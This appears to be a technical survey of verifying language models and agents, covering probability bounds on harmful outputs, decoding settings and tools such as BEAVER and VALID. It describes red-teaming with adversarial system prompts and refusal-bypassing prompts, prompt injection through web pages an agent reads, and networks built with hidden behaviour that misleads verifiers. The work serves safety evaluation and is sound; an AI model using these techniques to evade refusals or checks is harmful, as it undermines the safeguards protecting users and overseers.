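# Verifying generative models and agents: sampled outputs, long sequences and interaction with an environment

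## From one forward pass to sampled text and acting agents

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear step. One evaluation of that function is a forward pass, and most work in the field proves facts about a single forward pass whose output depends only on the input. Language models fit this setting poorly because they produce text through many forward passes, usually with a random draw after each. Agents fit it even less well because they also send commands to other programs and continue from the replies. A guarantee about a language model therefore has to cover the draws as well as the inputs, and a guarantee about an agent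 also has to cover the replies.

### What a one-pass proof establishes

The standard verification problem is to show that a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, formulates it this way. Together, X and Y make up the specification, which states exactly what behavior is acceptable. In robustness, the most studied case, X contains every image within some small distance of a given photograph, and Y contains every output in which the correct label gets the highest score. Testing cannot prove such a claim because X contains far too many images to try.

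*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses a tiny network to show how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The network computes 2x₁ + x₂ and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Suppose x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 2 to 3. The sum is then at least 2·0 + 2 = 2 and at most 2·1 + 3 = 5, and because it is never negative, the last step leaves it unchanged. Every output therefore lies between 2 and 5, which proves the specification "the output never exceeds 6" for all inputs in these ranges.

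The same method can be much too pessimistic. Albarghouthi's next example adds a number x to its own negative, so the output is always 0. With x between 0 and 1, the method bounds x by [0, 1] and −x by [−1, 0], then adds the two intervals as if x and −x were unrelated and gets [−1, 1]. These bounds are correct but so loose that a verifier relying on them could not prove that the output stays below 0.6.

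This is the difference between soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. It is complete if it always reaches the right verdict and never returns "unknown". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a sound method as one that produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples (inputs in X whose output falls outside Y), and a complete method as one that produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network. Extra computation can often recover some of the precision that a loose method loses. If we cut the interval [0, 1] into two halves and bound each separately, the output of the second example lies in [−0.5, 0.5] both times, which is enough to prove the claim that failed before. This splitting is the "branch" in branch and bound, and the strongest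 current tools combine it with much tighter ways of bounding each piece.

All of these proofs treat f as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer evaluates it in rounded arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a machine working in single precision and adding from left to right gets 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the exact function and still wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks with hidden behavior that appears only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

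The field holds an annual competition for such proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest one, lists networks from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million, but the largest is a single image classifier with 18 test problems, some of which let only one pixel vary. The benchmark for vision transformers, the image-processing relatives of language models, uses two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which the proposers deliberately made shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. In a benchmark about chatbots, the language model only turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the proofs concern a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that sorts those lists into two classes. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examines language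 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the smallest of which is about 50,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers.

Model size is only part of the difficulty. Even if a one-pass proof scaled to 70 billion parameters, it would establish a fact about only one list of probabilities, which users never see.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One forward pass takes a context (the prompt plus any text generated so far) and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In autoregressive generation, a decoding rule picks a token, the program adds it to the context, and the model runs another forward pass. This repeats until the rule picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities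 its tokens had when they were picked. For example, a response whose three tokens (including the end token) had probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.27.

The decoding rule is separate from the network, and whoever deploys a model has to choose one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) illustrates this with models that plan how to manufacture a part by choosing operations such as milling and drilling in sequence. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next operation. Sampling draws the next operation at random from the model's distribution, so the same part can get different plans on different runs.

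The decoding method matters for safety claims. If a specification forbids deleting files, and the forward pass assigns 97% probability to a harmless command and 3% to a deletion, greedy decoding never violates the specification, while sampling violates it about 3% of the time. The forward pass is identical, so it doesn't determine the violation rate on its own. Temperature and top-p also change the rate, because they reshape or cut off the distribution before the draw.

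Language models turn their internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, plain sampling gives every token a positive probability at every step, apart from rounding. Every possible text up to the length limit therefore has a positive probability, including all the unacceptable ones. This means the answer to the one-pass question, whether the output can ever leave Y, is yes for both well-behaved and dangerous models, which differ in the total probability of their unacceptable responses.

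Wadhwa and colleagues aim to verify this total, the combined probability of all complete responses to a given prompt that pass an oracle. The oracle is a fixed procedure that labels each finished response acceptable or not. It might search for forbidden strings, run a code analyzer or apply a trained classifier. Their guarantees hold relative to the oracle, so if a classifier wrongly passes a toxic reply, the reply counts as acceptable. Adding up the probabilities one response at a time is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of exactly 100 tokens.

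### Agents and what they meet

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task, and the model generates text. This text may contain a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to run a search, execute code or send a message. The program carries out the request and appends the result to the context, and the model generates its next output from the extended context. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call or the program reaches a limit. One complete sequence of outputs, calls and results is called a run.

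When a model acts, nobody can list its inputs in advance. After a few steps, its context contains search results, file contents and error messages that depend on its earlier calls and on the state of the world. Control engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the next input. Some of the context may also come from attackers, since anyone who can edit a web page that the agent reads can put text into its context.

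The second is that a run can violate a requirement even when each step is acceptable on its own. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to post to a public page, but if it reads the file and then posts the contents, it has leaked them. A proof that each output is acceptable on its own would miss this. The problem predates language models. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, remark that the one-pass properties they and three colleagues had earlier proved for networks modelled on the collision system ACAS Xu are "only sanity checks", because safety over time also depends on how the aircraft move after each piece of advice. Liu and colleagues exclude closed-loop safety from their survey.

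### The general form of a guarantee

Putting these pieces together gives a template for what a full guarantee has to state:

> For every prompt p in X and every environment e in E, a run of at most T steps under decoding rule D violates the specification with probability at most δ. The bound holds either with certainty or with confidence 1 − α.

X is the set of prompts, which may be a single prompt, a finite list, or every prompt that matches some pattern. The "for every" requirement is strict, and many published results replace it with an average over some distribution of prompts. The two can differ greatly. A model that always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others has an average failure rate of 0.1%, but the smallest δ that holds for every prompt is 1.

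D is the decoding rule with all its settings. E is the set of environments, where an environment is a rule, possibly random, that determines the response to each tool call given the history so far. If E contains only one test sandbox, the bound covers only that sandbox, while a bound over every conceivable environment must hold even if an attacker writes every search result. For an agent that works on the open internet, choosing E is probably the hardest of these decisions, and it is easy to leave the choice implicit.

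T is the horizon, the number of steps the guarantee covers. It needs a unit, because a hundred tokens and a hundred tool calls are very different lengths of run. The specification defines what counts as a violation, usually through an oracle applied to the finished response or run. δ is the largest failure probability the guarantee allows.

α is easy to confuse with δ. The probability δ concerns the random draws that happen when people use the system, whereas α concerns the draws that happened while somebody tested it. A tester who happens to see an unusually clean batch of responses will state a bound that is too low, and α caps how often the testing procedure may go wrong in this way.

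The standard one-pass result is a special case of the template with most of the slots empty:

| | Standard one-pass result | One sampled answer | Agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs X | A region of numerical inputs, often close to one example | One or more prompts | Prompts or tasks |
| Decoding rule D | None; the output is the list of numbers itself | Must be stated | Must be stated |
| Environments E | None | None | Must be stated |
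| Horizon T | One forward pass | Up to the token limit | Up to the step limit |
| Failure bound δ | 0 | Above 0 under plain sampling, unless no text can violate the specification | Usually above 0 |
| Certainty | Certain, for exact arithmetic | Certain or with confidence 1 − α | Certain or with confidence 1 − α |

Only X keeps its full role in the one-pass column. That is enough for an image classifier that returns one label, but it means the word "verified" transfers badly to sampled text and agents. A proof about a language model's forward pass, even one that holds for every prompt, leaves the decoding rule, the environment and the horizon unspecified.

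### Certainty, confidence and estimates

The last clause of the template separates three kinds of claim that people often report in much the same words.

A deterministic bound on a probability is computed from the model itself and is certain to hold under its stated assumptions. Suppose a verifier examines the most likely responses to a prompt and finds that acceptable ones carry 92% of the probability and unacceptable ones 3%. The responses that make up the remaining 5% could be acceptable or unacceptable, so the probability of an unacceptable response is between 3% and 8%. The bound is deterministic even though the model samples its tokens at random.

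A confidence bound comes from random samples and is wrong with at most a stated probability. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response to it falls below a chosen threshold. They sampled adversarial system prompts from a distribution and concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution were risky, for every task and model they studied. They computed a deterministic bound for each sampled prompt, so the 5% chance of error comes only from generalizing from the sample to the whole distribution.

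An estimate is a best guess without a guarantee. If 3 of 100 sampled responses violate the specification, the estimated failure rate is 3%, but the true rate could be 1% or 8%, and a second batch of 100 would probably give a different estimate.

The distinction already matters for one-pass verification. Most tools in the 2026 competition return proofs, though one of them, NNV, also has a mode for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". They have no stated error probability, so they are estimates in the sense used here. Ladner and colleagues record two penalties against SobolBox for incorrect results on an image-generation benchmark with 21 problems. Other tools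 also made mistakes. In the main track, 8 of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can still have bugs.

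## Bounding the probability of a bad answer to one prompt

The simplest guarantee about sampled text covers one prompt and one answer, with no environment. Under plain sampling, a model has some chance of giving any answer, so nobody can prove that it will never print, for instance, a particular person's email address. The probability of such an answer may still be small, and several groups have worked out how to bound it.

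### Why "never" is false under plain sampling

The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, producing what *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls a "dense" distribution. The claim "this model never outputs y" is therefore false for every text y that fits within the length limit.

Training can push the probability of an unwanted output towards zero but not to zero. For example, a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts a given text in one fixed way, although other tokens could usually spell out the same text. Nobody needs the model to produce those other spellings, yet according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) it gives each of them a nonzero, typically small, probability. Top-k and top-p sampling give some tokens a probability of exactly zero by deleting them before the draw, but any claim that an output is impossible then depends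 on the decoding rule as well as the network.

The question that remains is how much probability the bad responses have in total:

> P(bad) = Σ μ(s) · 1[s is bad]

The sum runs over all complete responses s to the prompt, μ(s) is the probability of s, and the bracket equals 1 if the oracle rejects s and 0 if it accepts.

There are far too many possible responses to add up their probabilities one by one, and the sum is hard to compute even for simple properties. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which requires a sum over every text that ends that way. This is hard partly because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the sum doesn't split into small independent pieces. It is even harder when the oracle is a neural classifier, because nobody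 knows how to compute the classifier's output on a long text efficiently from its outputs on shorter ones.

### The tree of possible responses

All the methods that bound P(bad) for one prompt treat the possible responses as a tree. The root is the empty response and has probability 1. Each node is a piece of text with one branch for every token that could come next, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. Expanding a node takes one forward pass, which gives the probabilities of all its children. These add up to the probability of the node.

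At any moment, each leaf in the explored part of the tree is a finished response that the oracle accepted, a finished response that it rejected, or unresolved, which usually means an unfinished text. No response belongs to two leaves, and the leaves' probabilities always sum to 1. Further exploration can only add to the accepted and rejected leaves, so the total probability of the accepted leaves is a lower bound on the probability of a safe answer, and the total probability of the rejected leaves is a lower bound on the probability of a bad one.

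Suppose accepted responses have total probability 0.90, rejected ones 0.06 and unresolved leaves 0.04, so the probability of a safe answer lies in [0.90, 0.94]. Suppose also that one unresolved leaf is an unfinished text with probability 0.03. A forward pass on it gives the end token a probability of 0.8, so the finished response has probability 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 and longer continuations have the remaining 0.006. The interval doesn't change until the oracle judges the finished response. If the oracle rejects it, the rejected total rises to 0.084 and the interval becomes [0.90, 0.916]. If the oracle accepts it, the interval becomes [0.924, 0.94].

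The argument holds for any order of exploration, so the search can use any heuristic to choose where to look. A poor heuristic gives a wide interval, but the interval is still correct.

### BEAVER

Wadhwa and colleagues turned the tree into a practical verifier, BEAVER. It stores the explored nodes in a token trie, a tree in which responses with the same opening share a path, and tracks the current leaves, called the frontier. In each round it takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a finished response, the oracle labels it without a forward pass. Otherwise, one forward pass produces its children, which join the frontier. The search stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes.

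BEAVER's worked example uses a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. The oracle rejects any command that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or `/etc/passwd` (the list of user accounts). The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` and `cat` 0.05 each, and an empty answer 0.03. With ε = 0.08, BEAVER follows the `ls` branch first and stops after eight forward passes. By then it has accepted responses with a total probability of 0.58 and rejected one with a probability of 0.09, so the probability of a safe answer lies in [0.58, 0.91]. The remaining 0.33 includes the whole `chmod` branch, which is certain to be bad. When no later token can undo a violation, the oracle can also reject unfinished text. In the example, this saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

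Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no verifier that starts from an empty tree and expands one node per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than a search that always expands the most probable leaf. Reaching tolerance ε means, by definition, expanding every unfinished text with a probability above ε. A text is never more probable than its own opening, so this search expands all of these texts before any others. Texts of equal length have total probability at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With a cap of L tokens, the search therefore needs fewer than L/ε forward passes, or fewer than 32,000 for L = 32 and ε = 0.001.

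The theorem's tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved leaf but not their sum, so many tiny leaves can add up to a wide interval. The theorem also doesn't show that BEAVER is the fastest way to learn whether a prompt passes some threshold, since a verifier that guessed well where the violations were might find out sooner. In practice, such guesses seem to matter little. Two other selection rules, one of which favoured branches where violations had already been found, needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes and changed the number of prompts certified as risky by at most two in 300.

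A real vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps only the most probable children of each node (at most 500) and at most 10,000 leaves in the frontier. It counts everything it discards as possibly safe, so the interval is wider but still correct.

#### What the experiments found

Wadhwa and colleagues ran five models on three tasks with 300 prompts each. The oracles checked responses for real email addresses from a leaked corporate archive, insecure C and C++ code, and toxic language. Every prompt paired a request with an adversarial system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's message), such as a persona that must never refuse. Responses stopped at 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two. The budgets were 500 and 2,500 forward passes per prompt. A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is below 0.9, as safe if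 the lower bound is at least 0.9, and as open otherwise.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The paper compares BEAVER with a baseline verifier that draws whole responses at random and adds up the exact probability of each new one. The baseline's bounds are just as sound, but every draw requires generating a full response, and repeated responses don't tighten the bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky and used 4.4 times fewer forward passes. With Llama-3.3-70B, for example, it certified 279 prompts against the baseline's 34. On insecure code, it certified only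 1.2 times as many. On the email task, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many forward passes.

In the table, "safe" means that at most one answer in ten is a violation, which is too loose for a deployer who needs fewer than one in a thousand. These settings could hardly support a stricter threshold. On insecure code, the discarded tokens and leaves alone held 2.4% of the probability for an average prompt, and running the search longer does not resolve it. Even at the one-in-ten threshold, 40% to 54% of the insecure-code prompts remained undecided.

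The bounds also depend on arithmetic that isn't perfectly repeatable, so they can vary between runs even though they are mathematically deterministic. Two runs with identical settings disagreed on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time.

The claim that at least 42% of prompts are risky also comes from this random sample of 300 prompts per task, using a standard interval for proportions (the Clopper–Pearson interval). Wadhwa and colleagues make the claim for all tasks and models in their introduction, but their detailed results support it only for the email task. On insecure code, the lower bound on the risky share is 27% for the best model, and on toxicity it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. Because open prompts count as not risky, the interval gives a valid lower bound on the share of truly risky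 prompts but not a valid upper bound.

BEAVER needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it to test a model behind a commercial interface. Its main results are for sampling at temperature 1. They also cover the response only up to the cap, so an answer that first turns toxic at its fortieth token counts as acceptable.

### Truncated trees and one-sided bounds

An earlier tool, LLMChecker, cuts the tree down in advance (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*). At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until they cover a share α of the probability, up to a maximum of k tokens, and sends all other tokens to a terminal state. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. LLMChecker passes this chain to Storm, an existing probabilistic model checker,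 which computes quantities such as the probability of ever reaching a certain kind of state.

The experiments covered 2 to 10 tokens. In one, Mistral-7B continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The checker computed a probability of 0.0365 that the text leaned towards male terms and 0.0030 that it leaned towards female terms. The chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took over 13 hours for the male terms alone.

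These numbers are exact for the truncated tree but only lower bounds for the model, because the terminal states may include more text of either kind. The probability left out of the tree can be large. If every step keeps a share α, the tree retains at least α^L of the probability after L steps, which is about 0.33 for α = 0.8 and L = 5. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026), which develops the method further, points out that even this bound no longer holds if, at any step, the limit of k tokens takes effect before the share α is reached.

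Kapoor and colleagues replaced the external checker with a faster built-in computation, and replaced word counts with a language model that judges whether a text is harmful. They then compared four models on 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, none of the four gave a harmful response. In the truncated tree, the average probability of a harmful continuation was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Testing one greedy answer per request does not reveal this hundredfold spread. However, the trees they report keep at most two tokens per step for eight steps, so the judge rates only the first eight tokens of a response. On a larger set of 540 prompts per model, most of them built to get around refusals, they compared this measure with the share of 100 sampled responses that a separate classifier rated harmful. The rank correlation was between 0.53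 and 0.73 depending on the model, which is high enough to rank prompts roughly but not to use the measure as an estimate of the failure rate.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give up the upper bound so that they can search for rare harmful responses. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the network's internal activations over each group, and take the difference as a "harmful direction". The search then expands leaves that combine a high probability with activations pointing in that direction. A misleading direction would not make the bound unsound, because the bound counts only harmful responses that the search has found, each with its exact probability. The method needs an oracle that treats every continuation of a harmful text as harmful too.

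With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, random sampling found no harmful answers to the test prompts, while the guided search almost always found some. In an experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4 and a prompt about an explosive, the search found harmful responses with a total probability of at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1 and at least 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at temperature 0.4. If the true probability at temperature 0.4 were equal to this lower bound, a billion requests a day would produce a harmful answer about once in 10²² years. It could be much higher, because the sampled responses, none of them harmful, showed with 95% confidence only that the probability was below 0.264. At temperature 1, the range between the lower and upper bounds is too wide to support a decision about deployment.

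A high enough lower bound on the probability of harm can prove a model dangerous, but no lower bound can prove it safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. The method certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in all four settings (20 against 47 in the most lopsided one) and none as safe. But the comparison uses a threshold of 10% bad answers, which suits BEAVER. The guided search is good at finding harmful responses with probabilities like 10⁻¹⁴, which a search that goes through leaves in order of probability and stops at 0.001 would never reach.

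### Bounding a given answer over all prompts

Every bound so far applies to a fixed prompt, but an attacker can write a different one. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a single bound that holds for every prompt. They consider a deployer who wants, for example, a medical chatbot to discuss only medicine, whatever users type.

Their method, VALID, puts a filter around the model. Alongside the large model L it uses a much smaller guide model G, trained from scratch on medical text only. L drafts a response y to the prompt x. The filter compares L(y|x), the probability L gives to the draft, with G(y), the probability G gives to the same text without any prompt, and releases the draft only if

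> L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a setting that controls strictness. If the draft fails, L writes another, up to T times, after which the system abstains.

In a single try, the system releases y with probability at most L(y|x), because L has to draft y first. It releases y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). One try therefore releases y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and T tries release it with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on x, so it holds for every prompt.

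Suppose k = 5, the system gets one try and the response has ten tokens. Then 2^(kN) is about 10¹⁵. If the response is off topic and G gives its tokens an average probability of 1 in 1,000, then G(y) = 10⁻³⁰, and no prompt can make the system release it with a probability above about 10⁻¹⁵. If the response is a medical answer and its tokens have an average probability of 1 in 10, the bound is about 10⁵. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit this answer, which is what the deployer wants.

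For a medical system built on Llama-3-8B, Emde and colleagues computed the bound for test answers on other topics. When they set k so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of good medical answers, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic answers. The unfiltered model scored 73.4% on a medical question set. Requiring a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic test answer lowered the score to 66.7%, and requiring 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%, because the filter rejected more correct answers.

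In exchange for covering all prompts, the method bounds the probability of each bad response separately, not their total probability. Ten billion different bad responses, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, would add up to certain failure even though each one respected its bound. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over all forbidden responses is intractable, since there are exponentially many and nobody can list them precisely, so they certify the worst case over a finite test set instead. They also suggest that a deployer who handles ten requests a second and can accept one bad response a year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. At that bound, the expected number of occurrences of one specific response is less than one a year, but the expected total for a test set of a thousand responses could be hundreds a year.

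The guide model G takes no prompt, so the filter can't tell whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that could reply "Once a year" to a question about how often to shower. G also captures little of a sentence's meaning and can't reliably distinguish it from its opposite, so the method can keep a model on topic but probably can't make it give good advice. The guarantee covers only the filtered system, so it doesn't hold if someone downloads L and runs it without the filter.

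### Long answers

BEAVER's main experiments stop at 32 tokens, which is a sentence or two. Ordinary answers run to hundreds of tokens, and code or reasoning to thousands. Whether the tree method can handle these lengths depends on how quickly the tree branches.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with a branching factor. The entropy H of the output distribution measures how unpredictable the response is, and exp(H) is the effective number of responses, meaning the number of equally likely responses that would be just as unpredictable. For responses of N tokens, the branching factor is B = exp(H/N), so the effective number is B^N. They found that alignment training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, divides the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, and in strong cases reduces it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

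Even a constant branching factor of 1.2 gives about 340 effective responses at 32 tokens and about 4 × 10³⁹ at 500 tokens. Assuming a constant factor is too pessimistic, since Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor often falls as a response goes on. But it would have to average about 1.014 to give only a thousand effective responses at 500 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues measured the cost directly. The email task, where the answer is a short address, took 19 forward passes per prompt on average, while insecure code took 1,139. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code they also lowered the tolerance in steps:

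| Tolerance ε | Forward passes per prompt | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 |

Each step takes about five times as much computation as the last and removes a little over a third of the remaining uncertainty. If that trend continued, an interval 0.01 wide would take roughly 80 million forward passes for one prompt and a 32-token answer. This crude extrapolation from three points suggests that faster hardware alone will not make such narrow intervals practical.

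The two verdicts also take different amounts of work. To certify that the probability of a bad answer is above 10%, a verifier only has to find bad answers whose probabilities add up to more than 10%, and a few likely ones may be enough. To certify that it is below 10%, the verifier has to show that acceptable answers make up more than 90% of the distribution, or more than 99.9% if the limit is 0.1%. When answers are longer and more varied, the second task becomes much harder than the first.

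Refusals can be among the hardest answers to certify as safe, because a model can decline a request in thousands of slightly different wordings, each with a small probability. Wadhwa and colleagues found this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. In 301 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking concluded in its reasoning that it should refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified the answer as safe in only 1 of them, found 9 risky and could not decide the other 291.

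The same experiment partly avoids the difficulty of long outputs. Exploring the full tree of reasoning chains was infeasible, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the 32-token answer that followed each chain. Each bound is deterministic for the answer given that chain, but it does not cover chains they did not sample. This limitation matters because the verdict often depended on the chain. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 9 of the 10 insecure-code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

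### What a guarantee relative to an oracle is worth

The totals above measure the probability that the oracle rejects an answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is bad. The true probability of a bad answer is at most the probability of a rejected answer plus the probability of a bad answer that the oracle accepts. The tree bounds the first term, but the method does not bound the second, and more search will not reduce it. A certificate of safety can therefore be wrong if the oracle accepts bad answers, and a certificate of danger can be wrong if it rejects good ones.

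The choice of cutoff sometimes matters little. In an earlier setup with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the score at which their toxicity classifier rejects a text from 0.4 to 0.8. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of risky prompts fell from 243 to 201, the largest change among the four models they tried, but the model was still risky on most of the prompts.

In other cases the oracle is too crude for the number to mean much on its own. Nazeri and colleagues used short lists of forbidden words as the oracle in three of their four experiments. One rejected answer, to a question about breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, warns that this is illegal and then names Scapy, a general-purpose library for handling network traffic. Another lists an explosive as an ingredient of itself, under a different chemical name. A search for outputs the oracle rejects will also find outputs it rejects by mistake,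 so false alarms may be more common among the search's findings than in ordinary output.

Incomplete text causes a different kind of error. Of the reasoning chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking whose draft code passed the security check, 49% led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line where the vulnerability would appear, so these cases don't show that the model reasoned safely and then acted unsafely.

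Unlike a bare failure rate, the tree records each labelled response with its exact probability, so a person can read the most probable responses in each total, correct any wrong labels, and move the exact probability of each relabelled response to the other total.

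## Decoding and sampling settings as part of the guarantee

The probabilities in a response tree are exact for only one decoding rule. If a deployer keeps the model and the prompt but raises the temperature, the probability of every response in the tree changes, and a top-p cutoff can remove whole branches. A certificate on the failure probability therefore holds only for the combination of weights and decoding rule it was computed for.

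### How a decoding rule turns scores into text

Sampling at temperature τ divides all the model's scores by τ before the softmax, so a token with score zᵢ has probability

> qᵢ(τ) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows them. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Greedy decoding is this limit, and most software decodes greedily when a user sets the temperature to 0.

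Top-k and top-p limit which tokens can be sampled. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.95. Both rules then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Most software applies the temperature first, so a higher temperature lets top-p keep more tokens at the same threshold.

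Let D stand for all of these settings together. The weights affect P(bad) only through the scores, which D converts into the token probabilities used to compute P(bad). The weights alone can't bound P(bad), because a decoding rule can ignore the scores and produce any text with certainty.

### One bad token under different settings

Suppose a model is writing a command and has four possible next tokens. At temperature 1, three harmless tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.12 and 0.05, and a token that starts a deletion has probability 0.03. Sampling at temperature τ divides the model's scores by τ, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so they sum to 1. At τ = 0.7, the deletion token's value becomes 0.03^(1/0.7) = 0.0067 and the four values sum to 0.796, so its probability is 0.0067/0.796, or about 0.8%. At τ = 1.5, the same calculation gives 0.0965/1.337,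 or 7.2%. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always picks the most likely token, so the probability is zero.

With a top-p threshold of 0.95, sampling at temperature 1 excludes the bad token, because the three harmless tokens already add up to 0.97. The bad token's probability becomes exactly zero. At temperature 1.5 the harmless tokens add up to only 0.928, so the bad token stays in and keeps its 7.2% probability. A certificate that relied on top-p to exclude this token would hold at temperature 1 and fail at 1.5.

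The number of attempts is a setting too, and the user chooses it. If one draw is bad with probability p, then k independent draws are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one of them is bad with probability

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the bad token in the example, this gives:

| Temperature | One draw, no top-p | One draw, top-p 0.95 | At least one in 10 draws, no top-p | At least one in 100 draws, no top-p |
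|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 0 | 8% | 57% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 0 | 26% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 53% | 99.9% |

Moving a sampling setting in one direction doesn't always make a model safer. Low temperatures and cutoffs reduce the risk in the table only because the bad token is the least likely of the four. If the bad token were the one with probability 0.80, greedy decoding would produce it every time. If it were the one with probability 0.12, a top-p threshold of 0.9 would keep it and raise its probability to 0.12/0.92, or 13%.

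The formula for repeated attempts matters most when a single bad answer can do harm, as with a leaked password. A prompt that barely passes BEAVER's threshold of one bad answer in ten would produce at least one bad answer in ten draws with probability 65%. When the probability p of a bad answer is small, the formula is close to k times p for k draws, so keeping the risk over 1,000 draws below 1% requires p to be below about 1 in 100,000. The formula assumes independent random draws for the same prompt. Forecasting failures over many different queries requires other methods.

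### Greedy tests and sampled tests

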